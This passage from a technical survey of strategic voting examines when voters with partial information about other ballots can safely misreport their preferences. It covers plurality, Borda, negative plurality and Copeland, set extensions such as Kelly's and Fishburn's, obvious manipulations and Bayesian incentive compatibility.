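Gori also tests how imprecise the counts can be, using the ranges of t consecutive numbers described earlier. In a computer calculation for five voters and three alternatives, safe lies exist up to t = 2 for plurality, negative plurality and Hare's rule, and up to t = 3 for Borda and maximin. With t = 3, a voter may know only that between one and three of the other four prefer a to b. By this measure, Borda and maximin are more vulnerable than plurality, which Nurmi had ranked as the most vulnerable.

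The table gives the results for large electorates with alphabetical tie-breaking.

| Rule | No information | Outcome | Majority graph | Pairwise counts | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | immune | manipulable | immune | manipulable | manipulable |
| k-approval, 2 ≤ k ≤ m−2 | immune | manipulable | immune | manipulable | manipulable |
| Negative plurality | immune | immune | immune | manipulable | manipulable |
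| Borda | immune | manipulable | manipulable | manipulable | manipulable |
| Copeland | immune | manipulable | manipulable | manipulable | manipulable |
| Maximin | immune | manipulable | manipulable | manipulable | manipulable |

### Knowing some of the ballots

Negative plurality looks like the safest rule in the table, but it does badly when voters know individual ballots. With 100 voters and five alternatives, bounds in *It's Not All Black and White* imply that a safe lie requires knowing 51 other ballots under plurality and between 19 and 21 under negative plurality. In general, the number is about n/2 for plurality and n/m for negative plurality, and every other positional rule is between these two, up to small constants. (The calculation allows abstentions and treats a tie as better than losing but worse than winning.)

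Under negative plurality, suppose a voter knows 21 ballots that all rank z, her least preferred alternative, last. The five alternatives average at most 20 last places each, so some alternative has fewer than z, and z cannot win. She can then safely rank her second-worst alternative last instead of z.

To manipulate plurality, a voter needs to know that her favourite has no chance of winning. Suppose she knows 51 of the other ballots, 50 for z and one for her second choice, y, and knows nothing about the remaining 48. Her favourite can get at most 49 votes, but y can tie with z at 50 if she and all 48 of those voters choose y. Voting for y is therefore safe and might help.

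Yoshimura proves a general result about rules that use only first choices. If such a rule is anonymous and unanimous, and the current winner still wins when another voter switches to it, then some voter who knows at most ⌈n/2⌉ other ballots can lie safely. The proof relies on a voter who is indifferent among everything below her second choice, which strict rankings do not allow.

A rule reaches this limit if it also elects any alternative that more than half of the voters name. Two examples are plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking and, for an odd number of voters, the median rule, which arranges the alternatives on a line and elects the median of the voters' favourites.

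When voters decide on several separate proposals, the number of ballots a voter must know to manipulate depends on the quota. If a proposal needs at least q of n votes to pass, the number for that proposal is min(q, n−q+1), and the threshold is the smallest such number over all proposals. With nine voters, the threshold is five under simple majority but only three if q = 7, because three opponents are enough to defeat a proposal. For example, a voter might want two proposals to pass together but prefer neither to only the second. Once she knows that the first will fail, she can safely vote against the second.

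Even a rule that can rarely be manipulated may require little information to manipulate. Suppose a group keeps the status quo unless everyone names the same alternative. When there are more voters than alternatives, this rule has the fewest manipulable profiles of any anonymous rule that uses only first choices and lets every alternative win, according to a 2007 result by Maus, Peters and Storcken that Yoshimura cites. Yet a voter may need to know only one other ballot to manipulate it. Suppose her favourite is x, but she also prefers y to the status quo. If she learns that a colleague has named y, she knows that x cannot win, so she can safely name y too.

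The limit of ⌈n/2⌉ does not hold if switching to the current winner can make it lose. In an example by Yoshimura, the alternatives are 0, 1 and 2. A unanimous choice wins, and otherwise the winner is the remainder when the sum of the votes is divided by 3. With at least four voters, no voter has a safe lie unless she knows all the other ballots. A single unknown vote could make the others' votes add up to a multiple of 3, and then whatever she votes for wins, so she should vote for her favourite. However, this rule can elect an alternative that nobody voted for, such as 2 when two voters choose 0 and two choose 1.

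## Rules with tied winners: results when voters know only the outcome

If a and b tie and the rule breaks ties alphabetically, voters learn only that a won, not that there was a tie. If the rule leaves the tie unbroken, they learn that the outcome is {a, b}, which can reveal much more about the other ballots. But a voter may also find it harder to judge whether a lie has improved the result, because her extension rule may not rank the two sets of winners. The extra information makes some lies safe, but unranked sets prevent others from being safe, so the results for single-winner rules do not simply carry over.

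Berzi and colleagues study manipulability when voters compare sets of winners using the Kelly extension and know only which set their honest ballots would produce. Whether Borda, plurality and negative plurality can be manipulated in this setting depends on the number of alternatives, m, and the number of voters, n.

| Rule | Size of the election | What a voter must know to have a safe lie |
|---|---|---|
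| All three | m = 2 | no safe lie, even with full information |
| Borda | m ≥ 3 | the outcome |
| Plurality | m ≥ 3, n = 2 or 3 | no safe lie, even with full information |
| Plurality | m ≥ 3, n ≥ 4 | the outcome |
| Negative plurality | m = 3, n−1 not divisible by 3 | the outcome |
| Negative plurality | m = 3, n−1 divisible by 3 | more than the outcome |
| Negative plurality | m ≥ 4, n ≤ m−2 | no safe lie, even with full information |
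| Negative plurality | m ≥ 4, n ≥ m−1 | more than the outcome |

Under Borda and plurality, hiding everything except the outcome never prevents manipulation. If a voter could gain by lying after seeing every ballot, she can also find a safe lie knowing only the outcome. Negative plurality is the only one of the three rules under which this secrecy can remove every safe lie.

A lie that is safe under Kelly's extension is also safe under Fishburn's and Gärdenfors's, so the entries that report manipulability hold under all three, though the other entries may not.

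With two alternatives, every positional rule is majority rule, and both alternatives win if the vote is tied. A voter who prefers a to b ranks the possible results {a}, {a, b}, {b}, from best to worst. Her only possible lie is to vote for b, which can never give her a better result. The same reasoning applies to qualified majority rules, where an alternative needs, say, more than two thirds of the votes to win alone and both win otherwise.

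### Two conditions that guarantee a safe lie

With three or more alternatives, the simplest misreport for a voter who dislikes the expected winner is to swap two neighbouring alternatives that she ranks above it. Berzi and colleagues identify two conditions under which such a swap is safe.

As before, F(p, q) is the set of winners when the other voters' profile is p and the voter reports q. Suppose F(p, q) = {z}, and q ranks x directly above y, and y somewhere above z. Let q′ be q with x and y swapped.

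- **Up-monotonicity:** for every voter and every choice of p, q, x, y and z that fits this description, F(p, q′) ⊆ {y, z}.
- **Up-sensitivity:** for at least one voter and one such choice of p, q, x, y and z, y ∈ F(p, q′).

Up-monotonicity means that when z is the sole winner, raising y can only leave z as the sole winner, make y and z tie, or make y the sole winner. Up-sensitivity means that raising y changes the outcome in at least one election.

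A rule that meets both conditions is manipulable under Kelly with outcome information. To prove this, take a voter, a ranking q and alternatives x, y and z for which up-sensitivity holds. Suppose the voter's true ranking is q and she learns that z will win alone. Her information set then contains every profile p with F(p, q) = {z}. By up-monotonicity, reporting q′ leads to {z}, {y} or {y, z} at each of these profiles. Since she prefers y to z, Kelly's extension ranks both {y} and {y, z} above {z}, so the lie never gives her a worse outcome than the truth. By up-sensitivity, y is among the winners after the lie at at least one of these profiles, so the lie sometimes gives her a better outcome and is therefore a safe misreport.

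If the voter votes honestly, a single alternative wins, and only an alternative the voter prefers can join or replace it. The proof therefore never compares two large sets, so Kelly's cautious way of comparing sets does not prevent manipulation here.

Neither up-monotonicity nor up-sensitivity is enough alone. A rule that always elects z is up-monotonic, but no ballot can change the outcome. The top cycle fails up-sensitivity because its sole winner must beat every other alternative by a majority. If a voter swaps two alternatives she ranks above that winner, all its contests stay the same, so it still wins alone. If a rule is up-sensitive but not up-monotonic, the swap may help at one profile and make something worse than z win at another.

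### Unanimous positional rules

Every positional rule is up-monotonic. When a voter swaps x and y, they exchange the points they had on her ballot, and all other totals stay the same. Since x moves down, its total cannot rise, and it was already behind z, so only y can catch up with z.

Up-sensitivity needs an election in which y actually does so. If the rule is unanimous, which for positional rules means w₁ > w₂, such elections exist for n = 4 and for every n ≥ 6. When n is even, the profile from the single-winner proof also works here. By reporting acb instead of cab, the voter moves candidate a into a tie with b, who was the sole winner. In the single-winner proof, alphabetical tie-breaking then elected a. Here the result is {a, b}, which she still prefers to {b}.

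When n is odd, that proof pairs the cab voter with k = (n−3)/2 ballots that start abc, k that start bac, and two more that start cba and bac. Here b again leads a by w₁ − w₂, and its lead over c is

(k−1)(w₁−w₃) + (k+1)(w₂−w₃).

This is positive whenever k ≥ 2, so the construction works for seven or more voters. With five voters, k = 1 and the lead is 2(w₂−w₃). This is zero if second and third place earn the same number of points, as under plurality. Then b and c each have two first places and a has one, so b does not win alone.

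Berzi and colleagues fill this gap with a different announcement. Suppose a voter with the ranking cab learns that a and b tie. With five voters, this happens if two of the others report abc and two report bac. If she reports acb, a gains w₁ − w₂ points, c loses the same number, and b's total stays the same. So a wins alone, which she prefers to a tie between a and b. This lie is even more attractive than the swap under a sole winner, because it improves the result at every profile she considers possible. In a plurality election, it is the familiar choice to abandon a third candidate when the other two are tied.

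Together these cases prove the general theorem that, with at least three alternatives and four voters, every unanimous positional correspondence is manipulable under Kelly by voters who know only the outcome. Reijngoud and Endriss's theorem for alphabetical tie-breaking has the same thresholds, and the two proofs share most of their examples. But neither theorem follows from the other, because leaving ties unbroken changes both what voters learn from the announcement and what counts as a better result.

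Some rules outside the theorem also meet both conditions. Under 2-approval, first and second place earn the same number of points, so the rule is not unanimous. Suppose there are four voters and four alternatives, and one voter ranks the alternatives abcd. Another voter approves b and d, and the other two approve c and d. If everyone votes honestly, d gets three points, b and c get two each, and a gets one, so d wins alone. If the first voter reports acbd instead, she approves c rather than b, and c ties with d. Since every positional rule is up-monotonic, this misreport is safe for her whenever she learns that d will win alone.

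### Two or three voters

The general theorem applies only to elections with at least four voters because smaller elections do not follow a single pattern. With fewer than four voters, Borda is manipulable whenever there are three or more alternatives, while plurality is never manipulable.

A Borda election has two voters and three alternatives. Voter 1's true ranking is bac, and she considers reporting bca. The table shows the result for each ballot voter 2 might cast.

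| Voter 2's ballot | Result if voter 1 reports bac | Result if voter 1 reports bca |
|---|---|---|
| abc | {a, b} | {b} |
| acb | {a} | {a, b, c} |
| bac | {b} | {b} |
| bca | {b} | {b} |
| cab | {a, b, c} | {c} |
| cba | {b} | {b, c} |

If voter 1 learns that the honest outcome is {a, b}, only the first row is possible, so she can deduce that voter 2's ballot is abc. Honest voting gives a and b three points each. Reporting bca lowers a to two points and raises c to one, so b, her favourite, wins alone. If she did not know the outcome, the same lie could turn a three-way tie into an outright win for c, her last choice.

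An alphabetical announcement would have been less useful to her because it would have named a in the first, second and fifth rows, leaving three possible ballots instead of one. In the fifth row, reporting bca makes c win, so this lie would not have been safe.

This example does not follow from the two general conditions. For voter 1 to swap two candidates above the winner, the sole winner must be her third and last choice. But that candidate gets no points from her and at most two from voter 2, while her favourite gets two from her ballot, so her last choice can never win alone.

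With more alternatives, the outcome no longer reveals voter 2's whole ballot, but the lie still works. Suppose voter 1's true ranking is bacd and the outcome is {a, b}. Voter 2 may have reported abcd, abdc or dabc, and reporting bcad makes b the sole winner in all three cases. The lie gives c an extra point, which would bring it level with b only if c had been exactly one point behind. Voter 1's honest ballot gives a one point more than c, so c could trail the tied winners by one point only if voter 2 gave a and c the same number of points, which a strict ranking never does. The difference is therefore at least two, and c stays behind b.

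With three voters, Borda does meet both conditions. Suppose one voter ranks the alternatives bac and the other two rank them cab. The scores are 4 for c, 3 for a and 2 for b. If the first voter reports abc instead, a ties with c, and the result changes from {c} to {a, c}. Adding alternatives at the bottom of every ballot raises the scores of a, b and c equally, so the example works for any larger m.

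Plurality is different because, with so few voters, a sole winner is either the voter's favourite or an alternative she cannot defeat. With three voters, if the other two share a favourite, it wins whatever she does. If they disagree, her honest vote either matches one of theirs and makes her favourite the sole winner, or creates a three-way tie that includes her favourite. In that tie, voting for anything else would remove her favourite from the winners. With two voters, her favourite wins or ties if she votes honestly. Voting for something else removes it from the winners unless the other voter also supports it, in which case her honest vote already makes it the sole winner.

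Under the Kelly, Fishburn and Gärdenfors extensions, a set of winners without the voter's favourite is never better than one that contains it. So with two or three voters, plurality is strategy-proof under all three, even with full information.

The cba voter in Conitzer and Walsh's three-voter plurality election can therefore lie safely only because of the tie-breaking order. If the rule breaks ties alphabetically and she hears that a, her last choice, will win, she can vote for b without risk.

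Adding a fourth voter changes the result for plurality. One alternative can then win alone with two votes while two others get one each, and a supporter of one of the losers can create a tie by switching to the other loser.

### Why negative plurality resists under Kelly

Negative plurality is up-monotonic, like every positional rule, but never up-sensitive. The rule counts only last places, and the alternatives that a voter ranks above the winner are not last on her ballot, so swapping two of them has no effect.

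A voter can change the result only by ranking another alternative, y, last in place of her true last choice, z. This gives y one more last place and z one fewer, which helps z because the alternatives with the fewest last places win. Whether the lie could leave her worse off depends on the outcome she has learned.

If z is already among the winners, the lie makes the outcome worse for the voter. No candidate had fewer last places than z, and the lie takes one away from z, so z wins alone.

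If a voter's last choice, z, loses along with at least one other alternative, she cannot rule out that only her ballot keeps z from winning. Each loser must have at least one last place, so there are at most n losers. The other n−1 voters may therefore have given all their last places to the other losers, with at least one for each, leaving her as the only voter who ranked z last. If she now ranks y last instead, z has no last places and joins the winners. Under Kelly, a set that contains her last choice is never at least as good as one that does not, so the lie is unsafe. For the same reason, reporting abdc was unsafe for the voter in the earlier three-voter election.

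The only remaining outcome is a tie between all the alternatives except z. In that case, everyone else may also have ranked z last. If they did, ranking y last instead removes y from the winners and leaves the other m−2. With four or more alternatives, at least two winners remain, all of which also win when she votes honestly. Kelly's extension never ranks two different sets that share two members. So in at least one profile she considers possible, she cannot say that the result of lying is at least as good as the honest one, which rules out the lie.

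So for m ≥ 4, a voter who knows only the outcome never has a safe lie under Kelly, though a lie can still benefit her. Suppose that everyone prefers a to b, nobody ranks either of them last, and every other alternative has at least one last place. The winners are then a and b. If n ≥ m−1, there are more voters than losing alternatives, so at least two voters rank the same loser last. If one of them ranks b last instead, that loser still has a last place and does not join the winners, so a wins alone, which she prefers to {a, b}. But she cannot know that this lie is safe, because she cannot tell from the outcome whether anyone else ranked the same alternative last.

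With m−2 voters or fewer, even this knowledge does not help a voter. The winners are then the alternatives that nobody ranks last, and there are always at least two of them. If another voter shares her last choice, ranking a different alternative last can only remove one winner. At least two winners remain, so the new set is not comparable to the old one under Kelly's extension. If nobody shares her last choice, ranking a different alternative last makes her true last choice a winner, which is not better for her either.

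### Three alternatives and the number of voters

The argument for four or more alternatives fails for three, because removing one of two tied winners leaves a single winner, which Kelly's extension can compare with the tie. Suppose a voter with the ranking abc learns that a and b tie, which means that they have equally many last places and c has more. She considers reporting acb, which moves her last place from c to b.

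| Voters | Possible last places for a, b and c | Results if she reports acb |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 0, 3 | {a} |
| 4 | 0, 0, 4 or 1, 1, 2 | {a} or {a, c} |
| 5 | 0, 0, 5 or 1, 1, 3 | {a} or {a} |
| 6 | 0, 0, 6 or 1, 1, 4 | {a} or {a} |
| 7 | 0, 0, 7 or 1, 1, 5 or 2, 2, 3 | {a} or {a} or {a, c} |

In elections with three, five or six voters, the lie always makes her favourite the sole winner. With four or seven, it might change the winners from {a, b} to {a, c}. Kelly's extension does not rank these two sets, so the lie is not safe. This change can occur only if a and b have t last places each and c has t + 1, which makes 3t + 1 voters in total. The lie is therefore unsafe exactly when n−1 is divisible by 3, which explains the arithmetic condition in the classification.

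A committee of seven choosing among three alternatives is safe from manipulation by voters who know only the outcome, but it loses this protection if one member joins or leaves. The result also assumes that the voter knows how many people are voting. If she isn't sure whether there are seven or eight, she can't rule out that misreporting her preferences would give her a worse outcome. Her uncertainty about turnout therefore gives the rule some protection that the theorem does not account for.

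Under negative plurality, a voter has a safe lie only if she learns that her first two choices tie and her last choice has lost. Under Borda and plurality, any voter in an electorate of six or more has a safe lie when she learns that her third choice has won alone. She can swap her top two alternatives without risk, and the profiles above, with the alternatives renamed to fit her ranking, show that the swap might help. "Manipulable" therefore covers a much wider range of situations for Borda and plurality than for negative plurality.

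### What changes under Fishburn's extension

With four or more alternatives, negative plurality resists manipulation partly because Kelly's extension cannot compare a set with a smaller subset that has two or more members, though Fishburn's extension often can.

Suppose four voters use negative plurality to choose among a, b, c and d. A voter with the ranking abcd learns that the outcome is {a, b, c}. The three winners must have the same number of last places, and d must have more. If each winner had one, d would also have one and would tie with them, so the winners must have none. All four voters therefore ranked d last.

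If she reports abdc, c is ranked last once and d three times, so the result is certain to be {a, b}. Fishburn's extension ranks {a, b} above {a, b, c}, so this misreport is safe under that extension.

Under Kelly it is not, because the two sets share a and b. Her other lies also fail, because ranking b last leads to {a, c} and ranking a last leads to {b, c}, each of which shares two members with the honest result.

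Berzi and colleagues generalise the example. With m ≥ 3 alternatives and n voters, negative plurality is manipulable under Fishburn by voters who know only the outcome, unless m divides n−1. The voter learns that all alternatives except her last choice tie for the win, and she ranks her second-worst alternative last instead. If her last choice has at least two more last places than each winner, it still loses after the lie, and only her second-worst alternative drops out of the winning set. If it has exactly one more, it replaces her second-worst alternative among the winners. When each winner has t last places, this second case requires n = mt + 1, so it can't occur unless m divides n−1.

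The converse is also true. If m divides n−1, a voter who hears that everything but her last choice ties for the win cannot rule out that her last choice has only one more last-place vote than the winners. For every other outcome, the earlier argument against lying still holds, because Fishburn's extension also never ranks a set with the voter's last choice at least as high as one without it. So under Fishburn's extension, negative plurality with outcome information is strategy-proof exactly when the number of voters is m + 1, 2m + 1, 3m + 1 and so on. This pattern, which seems peculiar to three alternatives under Kelly's extension, holds generally under Fishburn's. It also holds under Gärdenfors's extension, which makes all of Fishburn's comparisons and likewise never favours a set because it has gained the voter's last choice.

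The change is most striking in very small elections. With two voters and four alternatives, negative plurality is strategy-proof under Kelly even if each voter has seen the other's ballot. Under Fishburn, a voter can manipulate the rule knowing only the outcome. If a voter with preferences abcd learns that {a, b, c} won, she knows that both voters ranked d last. If she ranks c last instead, c and d get one last place each, and the result is {a, b}.

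What voters know about tie-breaking affects how organisers should read the classification. A voter who has no idea how a tie would be broken has good reason to be as cautious as Kelly's extension assumes. If the organisers announce that they will draw lots fairly, she can see that {a, b} is better for her than {a, b, c}. Keeping the ballots secret may then no longer protect the rule from manipulation, even though she has learned nothing new about the other voters. But she still has an opportunity to manipulate only if every alternative except her last choice ties for the win, which is common when a handful of people all reject the same option and very unlikely in a large electorate with varied preferences.

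### The Copeland rule

The revised paper by Berzi and colleagues also covers the Copeland rule. The arguments for the positional rules and known results on the Condorcet rule are enough to classify the Copeland rule under the Kelly extension when voters know only the outcome.

With two alternatives, Copeland is majority rule and no voter can gain by lying. With three alternatives and an odd number of voters, no pairwise contest can tie, so either one alternative beats both others and wins alone, or the three form a cycle and all win. Copeland is then the same as the Condorcet rule, which is strategy-proof under Kelly's preference extension even when voters have full information.

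With an even number of voters, contests can end in draws, which makes safe lies possible. Copeland is up-monotonic because swapping x and y on a ballot affects only the contest between them, so y's score can rise and x's can fall, but no other score changes. With three alternatives and four voters, the ballots cab, abc, bac and bca show that it is also up-sensitive. b beats c and the other two contests are draws, so b wins alone. If the cab voter reports acb instead, a beats c and ties with b for the win. Adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings extends the example to every larger even number, because each pair cancels out in every contest.

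With two voters and three alternatives, manipulability follows from a direct argument, as it did for Borda. A voter with the ranking abc who learns that a and b tie can deduce that the other ballot is bac. If she reports acb, b no longer beats c, and a wins alone.

With four or more alternatives, Copeland is manipulable for any number of voters. Suppose a voter whose ranking starts cabd learns that a and b tie, and she reports a ranking that starts acbd. Only the contest between a and c changes. If this raises a's score, a wins alone. If it doesn't, a and b still tie, because c can only lose ground. The lie is therefore never harmful. Two elections show that it can help:

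- **Two voters:** the other ballot is badc. Under honest voting, a and b both have a score of 1, c has 0 and d has −2. The lie turns a's draw with c into a win.
- **Three voters:** the other ballots are bdca and abdc. Under honest voting, a and b both have a score of 1, and c and d both have −1. The lie turns a's loss to c into a win.

In both elections, a becomes the sole winner. We can again add pairs of voters who rank these four alternatives in opposite orders, and put any further alternatives at the bottom of every ballot.

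Copeland is thus strategy-proof even under full information if there are two alternatives, or three alternatives and an odd number of voters. In every other case, voters can manipulate it knowing only the outcome. Under Kelly, keeping the ballots secret therefore doesn't make Copeland strategy-proof in any more cases if voters can still predict the outcome. The same is true of Borda and plurality, but not of negative plurality.

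## Other tests of a profitable misreport: extreme outcomes and expected utility

A voter who insists on a safe misreport will reject one that would backfire in even a single profile. Many people reason differently. Some consider only the best or worst result a ballot might bring, without working out which votes would bring it, while others accept a small risk for a likely gain. Theorists have built tests of manipulability on both kinds of reasoning. Except where randomised rules are discussed, the results below are about rules with a single winner and at least three alternatives.

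### Best cases and worst cases

Suppose a voter knows nothing about the other ballots and knows the rule only well enough to say which alternatives can win after each ballot she might cast. Call these alternatives the ballot's option set. Troyan and Morrill (2020), in *Obvious manipulations*, compare worst cases with worst cases and best cases with best cases. A lie is obvious if the worst member of its option set is better, by the voter's true ranking, than the worst member of the honest option set, or if its best member is better than the honest best. (Optimists and pessimists compare tied sets in much the same way, but here the set reflects ignorance about votes instead of a tie.)

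In the earlier two-voter election under negative plurality, for example, the voter's true ranking was bcad and she considered reporting bcda. Lying changes the possible winners from a and b to b and c, so her worst case improves from a to c.

An obvious manipulation always helps at some profile. If the lie improves the worst case, it helps wherever honesty gives its worst result. If it improves the best case, it helps wherever the lie gives its best result. So the voter can tell that lying might help without knowing which results the two reports give at the same profile. Troyan and Morrill show that she can tell this only for obvious manipulations, because for any other lie, a rule with the same option sets could pair the results so that the lie never helps.

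Few familiar rules fail the test. Aziz and Lam (2021), in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules*, show that an obvious manipulation requires a voter with a veto, meaning a ballot that prevents an alternative from winning when it otherwise could. Without vetoes, all ballots have the same option set. No voter has a veto under a rule that always elects an alternative ranked first by all voters but one. With three or more voters, plurality, plurality with runoff, Hare's rule and every rule that elects Condorcet winners therefore pass. Borda also passes.

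The exception is k-approval, which is obviously manipulable exactly when n(m−k) ≤ m−2. Each voter then rejects m−k alternatives, and at least two alternatives are always left unrejected, so the tie-breaking order picks the winner. Suppose three judges each reject one of 21 candidates, and the oldest candidate whom nobody rejects wins a prize. Only the four oldest can ever win. If a judge honestly rejects someone younger than these four, the possible winners are the three oldest. If she instead rejects the one she likes least of those three, the fourth-oldest replaces that candidate among the possible winners. This improves her worst case unless she likes the fourth-oldest least of the four. For a random ranking, the chance that an obvious manipulation exists is 17/21 × 3/4, or about 61%, which matches a simulation by Aziz and Lam with a million rankings. With 20 or more judges, the chance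 is zero.

In *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules*, Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2022) give an exact condition for a rule that uses only first choices to avoid obvious manipulation. If a voter can veto an alternative with some ballot, every ballot on which she names a different alternative must also veto it. If naming y excludes x but naming t does not, a voter who ranks t first and x last can improve her worst case by naming y. When the condition holds, her honest ballot already excludes everything she could exclude except her favourite, which remains possible.

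When voters decide on separate proposals, each with its own quota, the rule has no obvious manipulations exactly when every quota is between 2 and n−1. Yoshimura notes that these are also the quota rules under which a safe lie requires knowing at least two other ballots. But the two tests can give different results. The rule that keeps the status quo unless everyone names the same alternative has no obvious manipulations, yet knowing one other ballot can be enough for a safe lie.

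### Obvious but unsafe, safe but not obvious

Yoshimura also gives a rule for three voters that shows the opposite disagreement. Each voter names one alternative, and b wins if anybody names it. If nobody does, a wins if at least two voters name it, and c wins otherwise. A voter with the ranking abc considers naming b.

| Votes of the other two | Result if she names a | Result if she names b |
|---|---|---|
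| At least one for b | b | b |
| None for b, at least one for a | a | b |
| Both for c | c | b |

If the abc voter names b, b is certain to win, while an honest vote might let c win, so the lie is an obvious manipulation. It is not safe, because in the middle row an honest vote would elect her favourite and the lie elects b instead. No voter has a safe lie under this rule unless she knows both of the other ballots. Whether the abc voter should lie depends on how much she dislikes c and how likely she thinks the last row is, neither of which is part of the test for obviousness.

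A lie can also be safe without being obvious, even for a voter who knows nothing about the others' preferences. An example is voter 1 reporting acb instead of abc under Reijngoud and Endriss's four-voter rule, which elects Condorcet winners. All three alternatives can win after either ballot, so her best and worst cases stay the same. Aziz and Lam remark that a rule without obvious manipulations is immune to safe lies by uninformed voters. The four-voter rule is a counterexample, since their theorem on Condorcet winners shows that it has no obvious manipulations.

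### Voters who expect the worst

Plurality counts as not obviously manipulable, even though voters often desert hopeless candidates. Ikeda (2026), in *Worst-case Strategy-proofness*, therefore proposes a stricter requirement. At any profile where honesty gives a voter the worst result it can ever give her, no lie may get her a better one. Ikeda justifies the focus on worst results partly with an experiment by Kube and Puppe on the Borda rule, in which poorly informed voters lied more often to avoid their worst result than to bring about a preferred one.

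Borda fails this requirement, and so does plurality with three or more voters. Negative plurality with a fixed tie-breaking order meets it exactly when n ≥ 2m−1. With that many voters, the others can give two last places to every alternative except z, the voter's last choice, so z can win even if she ranks it last. Her worst possible result is then a win for z, and ranking another alternative last only helps z. When n ≥ m, no other positional rule with a fixed tie-breaking order meets the requirement.

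Negative plurality is immune to manipulation under outcome information in smaller electorates, from n = m−1 upwards. Suppose there are three voters and alternatives a, b and c, with ties broken alphabetically. If a voter with the ranking bac is honest, c can never win, so a is her worst possible result. If the other two both rank c last, she can make b win instead of a by reporting bca, so Ikeda's requirement fails. But when she knows only that an honest report will make a win, the lie is unsafe, because it elects c if one of the others ranks a last and the other ranks b last.

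### Obvious manipulations by groups

One voter rarely has a veto, which is why so many rules pass the individual test. Coalitions have more power. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, study coalitions whose members know one another's preferences and can commit to a joint report, but know nothing about how outsiders will vote. A joint lie is obvious if either of these conditions holds:

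- honesty could lead to a result that every member ranks below everything the lie could lead to;
- the lie could lead to a result that every member ranks above everything honesty could lead to.

Under this definition, immunity is almost never possible. Among rules that use only first choices, only dictatorships are immune. Rules that always elect an alternative ranked first by more than half of the voters are never immune with three or more voters, except when there are exactly four voters and three alternatives.

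The second result depends on a cycle of rankings. Suppose the voters are split into three groups, any two of which form a majority, and the groups have the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, with any other alternatives at the bottom. If *a* wins, the last two groups both prefer *c*. When they vote honestly, *a* can win, but together they can guarantee *c* by ranking it first, so their lie is obvious. The same argument works if *b* or *c* wins, and if anything else wins, everybody prefers *a*. Four voters cannot form three such groups, but if there are four alternatives, a cycle of four single voters works, because three of them always prefer the same other alternative to the winner. With four voters and only three alternatives, no such cycle exists, and some positional rules are immune. The rule with the vector (1, *t*, 0) is immune exactly when ½ ≤ *t* < ⅔, a range that includes Borda.

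The coalitions in these proofs are large. Under a rule that respects majorities, no coalition smaller than half the electorate has an obvious manipulation, and when the number of voters n is odd, the smallest coalition with one has (n+1)/2 members. Such a coalition can decide the outcome however the other voters vote, so it hardly needs information about them. But it is hard to assemble more than half of the electorate, learn what the members want and hold them to an agreement. Such coordination may be a realistic worry in a committee of five, but in a national election it looks more like ordinary majority politics than manipulation.

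### Not knowing how many others will join in

*Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?* (Slinko and White, 2008) considers voters who share a ranking but cannot coordinate. Each voter knows everyone's true preferences, but not which of the voters who share her ranking will tell the same lie. She has an incentive to lie if some group of these voters, including her, would gain by lying together, but she risks a worse outcome if too many or too few of them lie.

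Their main example is a Borda election with 94 voters:

| Ranking | abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 17 | 15 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

Under honest voting, b wins with 99 points to 96 for a and 87 for c. The abc voters would like to defeat b by reporting acb, and each who does so moves a point from b to c. If between four and eight of them lie, a wins. If ten or more lie, c wins, which is their worst result. Slinko and White call this overshooting.

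Undershooting occurs when too few voters misreport, which leaves them with a worse outcome than honest voting would. In another Borda election, ten voters have the ranking dabec, and b wins under honest voting. If eight or more of the ten report adebc, a wins, which they prefer to b, but if only two to six do, their last choice, c, wins.

A strategic vote is safe in this sense if the voter has an incentive to cast it and can neither overshoot nor undershoot. The acb voters in the first election can cast a safe strategic vote by reporting cab. If at least 13 of the 15 do so, c wins instead of b. Since b is their last choice, the outcome cannot get worse for them, however many misreport.

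Slinko and White prove that every non-dictatorial rule under which each alternative can win allows a safe strategic vote at some profile. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not immediately imply this, because the voter who gains in that theorem may share her ranking with others whose misreports would make the outcome worse for her.

One step of the proof shows how to get rid of undershooting. Suppose a set V of voters with the same ranking would get a better result if all of them reported L than if only some subset did. Take a largest such subset, and imagine an election in which its members truly have the ranking L. The rest of V are now the only voters with their original ranking. If one or more of them switch to L, the result is at least as good for them as when all of V report L, and therefore better than if none of them switch, so the lie is safe in the new election.

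### Honesty as the best bet

In the remaining tests, the voter assigns probabilities to the other voters' preferences. In 1988 d'Aspremont and Peleg introduced ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility while studying how a voting procedure can represent the distribution of power in a committee. They wanted a condition weaker than strategy-proofness because strategy-proofness implied that the committee has exactly one minimal winning coalition.

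In *Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs*, Bhargava, Majumdar and Sen (2015) assume that each voter expects the others to be honest and assigns a probability to every profile of their rankings. These probabilities may depend on her own ranking. A rule is incentive compatible for these beliefs if honesty maximizes every voter's expected utility, whatever utilities fit her ranking. They also give an equivalent definition in which, for every k, no lie raises the probability that one of her top k alternatives wins.

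A rule fails this test if misreporting raises a voter's expected utility for at least one utility function that fits the voter's ranking. A safe misreport raises expected utility for every such function, as long as the voter's belief doesn't rule out any combination of the other voters' preferences. So if a rule is incentive compatible for even one belief of this kind, a voter who knows nothing about the others' preferences never has a safe misreport.

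Whether a misreport counts as profitable can depend on the voter's beliefs. Consider a plurality election with three voters, in which voter 1's favourite wins any three-way tie. Voter 2 has the ranking abc and thinks that each of the others, independently, votes for a, b or c with probabilities α, β and γ. If she votes for a, then c wins when voter 1 votes for c and voter 3 does not vote for a, which has probability γ(1−α). If she votes for b, c wins with probability γ(1−β). So if she thinks b is more popular than a, voting for b makes c less likely to win, and she should do so if she cares mainly about avoiding c.

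Honesty is therefore best for every abc voter only if α ≥ β, and for a bac voter in the same position only if β ≥ α. If the belief doesn't depend on the voter's own ranking, both conditions must hold, so α = β. By the same reasoning for the other pairs, all three probabilities must be one third.

### Independent beliefs and dictatorship

*Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules* (Majumdar and Sen, 2004) shows that this fragility is general. If every voter considers all profiles of the others' preferences equally likely, a large class of rules is incentive compatible. But for generic independent beliefs, which exclude only special cases such as the uniform belief, a unanimous rule is incentive compatible only if it is a dictatorship.

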